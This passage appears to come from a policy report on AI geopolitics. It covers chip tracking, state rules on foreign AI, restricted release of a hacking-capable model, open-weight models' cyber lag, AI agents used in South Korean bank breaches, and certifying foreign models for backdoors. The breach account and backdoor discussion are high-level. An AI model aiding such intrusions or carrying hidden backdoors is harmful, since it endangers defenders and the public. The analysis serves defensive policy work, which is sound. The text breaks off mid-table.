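Later events supported the CAC's view that chip tracking was technically possible. Nvidia developed software that shows which country a chip is in, though Wccftech reports that installing it is optional. In November 2026 Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that the company could build the tracking the bill calls for. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's industry association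 had called the same requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. The bill would allow inspections or company attestations as alternatives to a signal from the chip. If Congress passes it with the signal requirement, Chinese buyers of future chips will be able to cite a published law as evidence of tracking.

Geopolitechs explains that the cybersecurity law lets the CAC question a company about a serious risk and order it to fix the problem. The summons itself was not a penalty, but a company that refuses such an order can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review was the larger threat to Nvidia. In May 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one after seven weeks, and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. The CAC said Micron's chips posed serious security problems but published no technical findings, so outsiders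 could not check whether it had found a flaw or was retaliating for American chip controls.

### Steering state buyers to domestic technology

Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip without waiting for proof. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites unnamed people who said the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies, advising most strongly against using the chip for government or national security work. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips.

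The security concern fitted an existing industrial policy of favouring Chinese products. A confidential 2022 order, known as Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. From January 2026, government buyers also mark down the price of Chinese-made goods by 20% when they compare bids. Ten days before the Nvidia summons, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign makers might have planted backdoors in chips, devices or software, and suggested that people in the most sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

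That suggestion makes sense for a small number of posts where a leak would be disastrous, even if a backdoor is unlikely. It is harder to justify for every data centre the state helps to pay for. In those data centres, the policy also guards against Washington cutting off the supply. Beijing has ample evidence of that danger, since Washington had cut off the H20 a few months earlier.

### Russian certification and "trusted" AI

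Russia's rules on state software cover both its nationality and its security. Since January 2016, state buyers have had to choose from a register of Russian software unless it contains nothing suitable. Since 1 January 2025, Presidential Decree 166, signed on 30 March 2022, has also banned state bodies and state-controlled companies from using foreign software in the most important parts of their critical infrastructure, such as power station control systems.

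Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) certifies the security products that protect state systems. Its laboratories look for vulnerabilities and for "undeclared capabilities", which are functions the maker has not documented. This is a direct search for backdoors. The laboratories can read the source code of ordinary software, but they can't inspect a language model the same way because its behaviour comes from its weights. A certificate for the firewall or operating system around a model therefore gives little assurance about the model itself.

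FSTEC's Order 117 on protecting state information systems, which took effect on 1 March 2026, includes rules for AI. It forbids agencies from giving restricted information to a model's developer, even to improve the model. It also requires checks on the model's answers and the use of "trusted" AI technologies. The ban on sharing data with developers covers Russian companies as well as American ones, and an agency can comply with it by running a model locally, regardless of who trained it.

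Russia's national AI strategy, as amended in February 2024, defines trusted AI technologies as ones that meet security standards, follow principles such as objectivity and non-discrimination, and cannot harm people or the interests of society and the state. The definition does not mention nationality. No current model could meet it, since nobody can show that a language model cannot do harm. In practice, its meaning depends on who decides which models qualify.

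President Vladimir Putin has been more explicit about nationality. In November 2023 he complained that Western generative models ignored or cancelled Russian culture, and called foreign dominance of the field in Russia unacceptable. Two years later he said Russia must have its own generative models because it could not allow critical dependence on foreign systems. His complaint about culture resembles American objections to Chinese models that repeat the Communist Party's line. CAISI and others measured the slant in Chinese models with sets of questions, whereas Putin described the bias in Western models only in general terms.

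### Russian products on foreign weights

Some of Russia's best-known models began as foreign ones. T-Bank, a large online bank, released T-Pro in December 2024 after training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 further on Russian text. It had built a smaller model on Meta's Llama 3 earlier that year. Yandex, Russia's leading search company, said in February 2025 that it had used Qwen weights as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro. The state-controlled bank Sber says it trained its GigaChat models from scratch.

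The register of Russian software was not designed to identify products built on foreign models. A product qualifies if Russians hold the rights to it, payments to foreigners stay below 30% of its revenue, and nobody can update or control it from abroad. Alibaba published under a free licence the Qwen2.5 weights that T-Bank used, so a Russian company that uses them owes Alibaba nothing, and Alibaba cannot alter the company's copy. A product built on Qwen could arguably meet all three conditions.

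Building on a downloaded Chinese model is reasonable for a state that worries mainly about losing access. Microsoft and many other American companies suspended sales in Russia in March 2022, but a supplier can't withdraw a model that has already been downloaded. A Russian agency that uses a Qwen derivative still relies on training choices made in Hangzhou, however. If Putin's concern is the view of the world built into a model, it applies to Chinese models as much as to American ones.

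Russia's relations with China help explain its tolerance of Chinese models. At the start of 2025, Putin instructed the government and Sber to work with China on AI research. Chinese models could still contain backdoors, and Russia and China have spied on each other before. A Russian official who accepts Qwen but rejects Llama on security grounds is judging the likely intentions of the Chinese and American governments, since neither model is easier to inspect.

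### What each state's law can compel

Each side points to the other's laws on access to company data. The table sets out the main ones.

| Law | Who must comply | What it compels | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law (in effect 28 June 2017) | All organisations and citizens | Support for intelligence work, and secrecy about it | None required |
| China: Data Security Law, Article 35 (1 September 2021) | Organisations and individuals that hold data | Cooperation when police or state security collect data for security or criminal cases | None required. The agency follows "strict" approval procedures of its own. |
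| United States: Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (July 2008) | Communications and computing providers in the US | Help in collecting the communications of foreigners abroad | A special court approves the rules each year but not each target. Providers can challenge an order. |
| United States: CLOUD Act (23 March 2018) | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | Data they control, wherever in the world they store it | A judge must approve a warrant for the content of messages. Some other records need less. |
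| Russia: "Yarovaya" amendments (storage of messages from 1 July 2018) | Telephone, internet and messaging companies | Storage of messages for up to six months, access for the security services, and decryption keys | The law requires a court order to read messages, but the services need not show it to the company. |

Article 7 of the Chinese intelligence law is the broadest of these provisions. It requires every organisation to "support, assist and cooperate" with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. In a 2018 opinion for Huawei, lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that these articles did not oblige a company to plant spyware. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little because a Chinese company cannot realistically refuse the security services or beat them in court.

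American law gives companies more ways to resist government orders. In 2016 Apple publicly fought an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the FBI withdrew the case after finding another way in. But the law gives much weaker protection to foreigners whose data a company holds. Section 702 is designed to collect their communications, and the court does not rule on each person individually. OpenAI's ability to challenge an order would therefore do little to reassure a Chinese official about typing secrets into its chatbot.

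The two systems differ more clearly on tampering. Section 702 requires providers to help the government acquire communications, but it does not mention altering a product to give foreign customers bad answers. Article 7 does not mention this either, but "support" for intelligence work is vague enough to include it. American officials therefore have somewhat more reason, based on the laws' wording, to suspect manipulated training than Chinese officials do, though the wording of Article 7 is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a model.

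None of these laws gives a state access to prompts that never leave the user's computer, so they give countries little reason to ban locally run copies of a model.

### Projection and evidence

States can also act without using these laws. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described American agents opening parcels of network equipment on the way to foreign customers and installing implants. These cases support Beijing's warning about foreign hardware better than anything the CAC cited about the H20. They show that American agencies have been willing to compromise equipment sold to foreign customers, so the chance of a backdoor in an American chip is not negligible, but they don't show which chips, if any, have one.

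The same history could mislead American officials. Because they know that their own side turned a respected supplier into a source of intelligence, they may expect China to do the same with Alibaba or DeepSeek. Although it produces distrust, that expectation is mirror-imaging if it rests on American experience instead of evidence about China. The Czech finding that hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security attacked the foreign ministry is such evidence, and it shows that Chinese intelligence wants foreign governments' secrets, though breaking into a network is a different method from corrupting a model.

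Chinese officials may make a similar mistake about how American companies relate to their government. China expects companies to help its security services, so its officials could easily see Anthropic's tracking code or Nvidia's software as the American government's work. But both companies have openly opposed that government. Nvidia argued against kill switches, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon over the use of its models. They could still cooperate secretly on other matters, as Crypto AG did with the CIA, but a company's nationality is a weaker guide to its conduct than the ministry's warning implies.

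## Do release and military decisions count on rivals showing the same restraint?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model benefits more if its rivals hold back too, and the same is often true of an army that limits the decisions it leaves to machines. Both have to estimate what rivals will do or choose a policy that makes sense regardless. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government restricted models that were unusually good at hacking, and within five months it was clear how Chinese developers would respond.

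### Restricted access to Mythos

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release and gave it to about 50 organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim is to give defenders a head start. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

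Anthropic did not expect its rivals to hold back. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and warned that they might reach people not committed to using them safely. Its plan depended on a delay long enough for defenders to fix the worst flaws.

The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that White House officials objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to a larger group of about 120 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June the company released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests. It kept Mythos 5, which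 has fewer safeguards, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Three days later the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

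Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too.

| Date in 2026 | American limits on access | Chinese open-weight models |
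|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and restricts Mythos 5 | |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models | |
| 16 June | | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 |
| 16 July | | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 and announces that the weights will follow |
| 28 August | | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |

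A ban on foreign users delays foreign attackers only while nobody else offers them a comparable model. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability about equal to that of Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, so it did not match Mythos. But Chinese companies had said publicly that they meant to catch up. In June Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said the company would probably have an open model to rival Fable by the end of the year, and the Chinese security company 360 Technology said it had built its own version of Mythos, as Axios reported. These announcements are partly marketing, but they gave officials reason not to expect Chinese developers to copy Anthropic's caution.

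Critics argued that the restrictions held back American developers while China caught up. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that after two weeks Anthropic received permission to supply Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies, but Fable 5 was still unavailable on 1 July. OpenAI had also scaled back its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The criticism is stronger about lost sales than about security. A six-month delay still has some value if a rival model arrives six months later, so it matters how far behind rivals are.

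### How far behind are the open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute measured how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It gave both kinds of model the same tests, identified the earlier closed model that an open-weight model roughly matched, and counted the months between their release dates.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest were for a technically minded novice, and the eight hardest would normally need someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

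The institute also tested the models on simulated network attacks, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack it later used to test Kimi K3. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The two results for GLM-5.2 give the headline lag of four to seven months. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The range does not cover every result. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking even when new. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it had few networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

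The Chinese models matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, so the figure also doesn't show how long China needs to match Mythos. The institute saw a much larger jump in ability in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said its result did not predict how soon open models would make the same jump. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) could give the impression that the Chinese models had nearly caught up with Mythos, because it says the institute compared them with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

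Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was less than three points below the score CAISI had given Mythos Preview. Z.ai released the weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, different organisations ran the two tests, and a developer's own score on one benchmark can overstate its model's ability. The comparison suggests that a Chinese open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at one important skill, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was equally good at carrying out a whole attack.

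Low cost may matter to attackers as much as ability. The institute estimates that a full-length attempt on one of its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. More attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

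### What withholding a model buys

Suppose that withholding a model gives defenders 12 months to prepare if rivals hold back, and 5 months if they do not. These figures are illustrative, though five months lies within the range that the UK institute measured. If *r* is the probability that rivals hold back, the expected time is

12*r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 + 7*r* months.

If restraint is 80% likely, the expected time is 10.6 months. If it is 20% likely, the expected time is 6.4 months.

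The difference of 4.2 months is large, but withholding gives a developer at least five months to prepare in either case. A developer that thinks five months is worth the lost sales can withhold the model without taking a view on China. One that needs six months to justify them should withhold if *r* exceeds one in seven, or about 14%. Anthropic's decision in April was of this kind, since it expected others to catch up soon and still saw value in the delay.

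Plans for using the time depend more on the assumption. The 10.6-month figure is a weighted average of two possible outcomes, 12 months and 5 months. Suppose a bank needs nine months to replace its old systems. There is a one-in-five chance that attackers will have a comparable model four months before the bank finishes, but managers who look only at the average may think they have time to spare. The bank can limit this harm from mirror-imaging by fixing the most dangerous flaws in the first five months.

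The worst-case assumption leads to a different loss. An official who feels certain that rivals will publish may see no point in withholding a model and let its developer release it at once. That gives up five months even if the official is right, and twelve if not. The release may also make the prediction come true, since a rival has little reason to hold back an ability that everyone already has.

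It is easy to set *r* too high, because it is the probability that every capable rival holds back. If five developers each had an 80% chance of holding back and decided independently, the chance that all five would do so would be only 33% (0.8^5), and the expected time would fall to about 7.3 months. Chinese developers' decisions are not independent, though. Beijing could order them all to hold back, so the government's attitude matters more than any one company's.

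Anthropic has described what would make *r* high. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that a real slowdown would require several leading laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. No system for this exists, and Anthropic notes that governments took decades to build comparable ones for nuclear missiles.

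### The South Korean breaches

The first reports of AI-assisted break-ins at South Korean banks came on 30 September 2026, almost six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls the break-ins the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The records included names, contact details and national registration numbers, but regulators had found no evidence that the attacker took account or card numbers.

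The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source agent that automates penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network to find its weaknesses. A Chinese engineer had published it on GitHub earlier that year. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) explains that ARTEX has no language model of its own and connects to outside ones. CrowdStrike, which found the attacker's files, concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It did not link the person to any known group or government.

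CrowdStrike's account of the models makes it harder to draw a simple lesson about Chinese openness from the attack. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. The GLM and Grok sessions ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller rather than running it on a private computer. A host could therefore have noticed and stopped the attack, but apparently none did in time.

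The case shows that a criminal had GLM-5.3 about a month after Z.ai published its weights, but it doesn't show that the attacker needed the model. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found security failings at 130, including missing updates, software that its maker no longer supported, and no monitoring at night. A weaker model or a patient human could have exploited many of these failings.

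The breaches also show that a delay helps only the defenders who can use it. South Korean rules separate banks' internal networks from outside services, which limits the banks' use of external AI to look for flaws. Lee reports that regulators had been discussing an exception for security work since June and were still considering it in October. All of Project Glasswing's named launch partners are based in the United States, and the June order barred foreigners from Mythos 5. If Washington withholds its best models from allied defenders because it assumes attackers will have nothing similar, those defenders will have had no head start when a Chinese developer publishes a similar model.

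After the attacks, ARTEX's developer stopped updating the tool and closed its source code because of the misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). People who already had a copy could still use it.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

Military restraint is harder to observe than the release of a model, since nobody has to publish a weapon's settings. The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, so an officer might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then let the weapon find and attack targets within those limits.

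The directive also requires realistic testing. Senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new weapons that would select and attack targets by themselves, both before development begins and before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The 2023 version was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in the terms of its agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon can change this policy without a vote in Congress, but a 2023 law requires it to report any change within 30 days.

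Nothing in the directive depends on what China or Russia does. Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could make a weapon attack the wrong target. An army benefits from weapons that don't fire on its own side or on civilians, even if its enemy takes no such care. Much military testing is useful for the same reason. A rule that forbids an effective weapon, on moral grounds or to prevent escalation, is different because the army may give up an advantage that its enemy keeps.

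The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, describes military AI as a race that the faster side wins. It tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI, and it lists testing and certification among the processes that could block rapid use. It calls for contracts that permit any lawful use of a model, a term that later became the main point of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The strategy does not repeal Directive 3000.09, but an officer who must follow both will face pressure to test less.

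The comparison between moving slowly and moving carelessly has the same form as the calculation of *q* and *W* in the first section. It depends on how fast rivals are really moving, how often an insufficiently tested system fails, and how bad each outcome would be. The public strategy contains no estimates of these.

American officials have often said that rivals will accept fewer limits. In 2015 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, predicted that authoritarian governments would be drawn to full automation because they do not trust their own people, and cited Soviet plans for an automated strike system. In 2023 Richard Moore, an Air Force general, said American society had a moral compass that some others lacked. During the dispute with Anthropic in 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the United States had to be prepared for what China was doing.

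Work's argument at least gives a reason, which can be checked against history. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure a nuclear counterattack if its leaders were dead. But according to *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and chose one that left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Their distrust of subordinates had not led them to trust a machine completely.

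### What Chinese military writers say

The best public evidence on Chinese military attitudes to AI comes from journals and newspapers. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts. The experts raised many concerns that would be familiar to American weapons testers. They worried that AI systems were untrustworthy and hard to explain, that the army lacked good data from real combat, and that enemies could deceive or hack its systems. They also thought China needed better ways to test military AI.

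This is good evidence against the claim that Chinese officers do not care whether AI works. It is weaker evidence that the army has effective safeguards, since an expert who complains about poor testing is also reporting that testing is poor. Journal authors often teach at military universities rather than command troops, and a commander under pressure may overrule them. American readers may also give too much weight to worries that resemble their own, a subtle form of mirror-imaging.

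Political control could make the Chinese army either more or less willing to let machines make decisions. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and political officers share authority with commanders. A party that wants to control every important decision has reason to dislike a machine that decides by itself. But Chinese leaders have also complained for years that many officers can't judge a situation or make decisions under pressure, which makes automation attractive. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, noted the army's habit of centralising command and its shortage of skilled people. In early 2025, the army's newspaper argued that AI should help commanders decide, not replace them. That fits the Party's interest in control, but it doesn't show what the software in the army's drones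 allows.

Purchasing records show more of what the army does, though they rarely cover safeguards. Another CSET report, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that many suppliers were companies and universities outside the traditional arms industry. The notices show that the army is buying AI widely, but a notice for a targeting system does not specify who must approve an attack.

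Since 2018 China has supported a ban on using "lethal autonomous weapons", but the ban would leave most autonomous weapons legal. China defined theّterm as weapons that, among other things, no human can stop once they have started and that learn by themselves to exceed what people expected. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that. Because the ban sounds stricter than American policy, a foreign official who reads the phrase as an American or European campaigner would use it will overestimate China's restraint.

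In February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a set of principles on the responsible military use of AI. Neither the United States nor China signed. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would like limits but fears being the only one to keep them. That description fits rules that give up a real advantage better than it fits testing, because an army that skips tests on the assumption that its rival does too puts much of the risk on its own soldiers, whether or not the assumption is right.

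The United States has already suffered from one large overestimate of a rival. In the late 1950s, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built up its own force. Belief in a missile gap was only one cause of this arms race, but it made restraint politically difficult in Washington.

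A similar cycle could develop over AI testing. Chinese officers can read the Pentagon's January strategy, which gives them better evidence that Americans will accept imperfect AI than most American officials have that China will. If Chinese officers respond by testing less, American officials can cite this as proof that they had been right.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. It was the first time the American and Chinese leaders had made such a statement together, though the United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. The statement required neither side to give up much, since no leader has an obvious reason to let a computer start a nuclear war.

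The statement did not define human control. It covered the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not mention the systems that detect an attack, recommend targets or summarise reports for the leader. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning formally makes the decision, but may have no way to check the warning. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. A later officer might have less reason to doubt a system that has been right thousands of times.

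The two governments also did not agree on any inspection or exchange of technical information. Verification would be difficult even if they wanted it, because each keeps its nuclear command system highly secret, and an inspector who saw one version of the software could not be sure that the army would use the same version in a crisis. The statement shows what both leaders were willing to say in public, but a military planner who concludes from it that Chinese command centres have a safeguard in place is making an assumption.

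The history of biological weapons shows how badly an unverified promise can fail. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments learned the programme's real size only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

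Nixon's decision was still sound because it did not depend on Soviet honesty. His advisers had concluded that biological weapons added little to the security the United States already had from nuclear weapons. Other officials could still have mistaken the treaty for evidence that the danger had gone, and so neglected vaccines, detectors and intelligence. Under the Lima statement, the United States can similarly keep humans in control of its own weapons for its own reasons, while continuing to prepare for the possibility that Chinese warning systems rely heavily on AI.

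### Encouraging a rival's safeguards

Governments can sometimes make a rival's safeguards more likely, so they do not have to choose between trusting those safeguards and assuming that there are none. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered electronic locks, later called permissive action links, to be installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe. Without the right code, a soldier or thief who had a weapon could not set it off.

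In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the locks at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. American officials had a selfish reason for this, since locks on American weapons would not stop a rogue Soviet officer from firing a missile that killed Americans.

McNaughton did not need to know whether the Soviet Union already had such locks. If it lacked them, the speech might lead it to build some. If it had them, or controlled its weapons in other ways, the United States lost very little, because a lock on a warhead does not help anyone launch a surprise attack. The Soviet leadership already guarded its warheads closely and often stored them apart from the missiles. It later used coded locks, but historians can't easily separate the effect of the American disclosure from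 the leadership's own wish for control.

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, examines the limits of this method in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that a state can share a simple safety technology by describing the general idea, but that a complex one requires engineers from both sides to work closely together. This collaboration requires trust and may reveal how the weapons work. In the 1990s, China sought American help with nuclear locks, but Washington declined.

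AI safeguards vary in the same way. A developer can publish a method for finding backdoors without revealing how to build a better weapon, and a Chinese laboratory can use it without contacting the developer. A detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen is more dangerous to share, because the questions and correct answers could help an attacker. Military tests raise a similar problem, because an enemy can learn how to defeat a targeting system from a report on how it fails.

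## How can a foreign model be certified without assuming the answer?

The closest precedent for certifying a foreign AI model is Britain's inspection of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. British inspectors could read Huawei's source code, but after ten years they could offer only limited assurance that the risks were under control. An AI model is harder to inspect because nobody can read its weights the way they can read source code.

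### How Britain inspected Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it but did not direct its work, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. The staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say on which products the centre examined. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, but did not assess its technical work.

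In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board still assured the government that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security. By 2018 the board gave only limited assurance, and in March 2019 it explained why in detail. The centre had evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and memory errors that an outsider could trigger over the network. Huawei's code also contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, according to Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development*. Whenever someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and fix every affected copy.

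The inspectors also could not be sure that the source code they read matched the software Huawei shipped. A build process translates source code into the binary program that the equipment runs. If inspectors cannot reproduce the binary from the source, the company could show them the source code of one program and ship another. Huawei supplied four products for this check in 2018, and the work exposed wider flaws in its build process. In 2020, eight product builds met the NCSC's standard, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year.

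The NCSC did not believe that the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quotes that sentence and calls for common security standards across the industry. The NCSC's judgement covers only the defects it knew about, and an accidental flaw can be as useful to a spy as a planted one. Still, the judgement shows that inspectors can report bad engineering without treating it as evidence of state interference.

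### Why Britain removed the equipment anyway

In January 2020 the NCSC advised operators to keep "high-risk vendors" out of the most sensitive parts of their networks, such as the core, and to limit them to 35% of the equipment elsewhere in new networks. The criteria in NCSC (2020) include the quality of a supplier's engineering, its past conduct and its ability to keep supplying Britain. They also include the home state's influence over the supplier, that state's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and laws that could force the supplier to break British law. Huawei did badly on both the technical and the political criteria, but the NCSC warned operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor was Chinese.

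This policy lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions, so Huawei could no longer get chips it had designed if their makers used American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around other companies' chips or develop new chipmaking tools without American technology. The NCSC judged that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be "extremely challenging" and perhaps impossible. The sanctions also threatened to stop Huawei from sending products to its own inspection centre, until the centre moved to a separate company in November.

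In July the NCSC advised operators not to buy 5G equipment affected by the sanctions, but it was still willing to manage the risks of equipment already in use. Ministers decided to have that equipment removed too. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced legally binding notices to 35 operators, with a deadline of the end of 2027.

Britain removed Huawei's 5G equipment without publicly showing that it contained a backdoor. The NCSC changed its advice because it expected to lose the ability to inspect future products. Certifying an AI model would raise a similar problem, because a careful inspection of GLM-5.2 reveals little about GLM-5.3.

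### The EU's 5G toolbox

EU governments also combined evidence about products with judgements about states. Their national cyber security authorities agreed on a common approach in the NIS Cooperation Group's *Cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2020), known as the 5G toolbox. Its nine risks include poor product quality and state interference as separate items, and it counts the laws of a supplier's home country as a possible vulnerability. According to the Atlantic Council's *5G fears*, the EU's earlier risk assessment also considered a supplier's links to its government.

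According to the European Commission, EU governments agreed to assess each 5G supplier's risk profile and, where necessary, exclude high-risk suppliers from critical parts of the network. But each government decided for itself whether a risk was present. ECIPE's *5G toolbox in 2025* reports that Belgium, Denmark, Portugal, Romania, Sweden and the Baltic states introduced exclusions, while many other EU countries were more permissive. These countries all had the same method and access to much of the same evidence about the equipment. Differences in cost and existing networks may explain part of the split, and so may different assumptions about China.

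### How much a clean test can change

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model contains a backdoor. A test that would find a backdoor 30% of the time finds nothing. Let *p* be the estimate before the test and *d* the chance that the test finds a backdoor if there is one. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

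The numerator is the chance that the model has a backdoor and the test misses it. The denominator is the total chance of a clean result. In this example the answer is 0.035/0.985, or about 3.6%, so the official has learned very little. A test that finds 95% of backdoors would lower the estimate to about 0.3%.

| Estimate before the test | After a clean result from a 30% test | After a clean result from a 95% test |
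|---|---|---|
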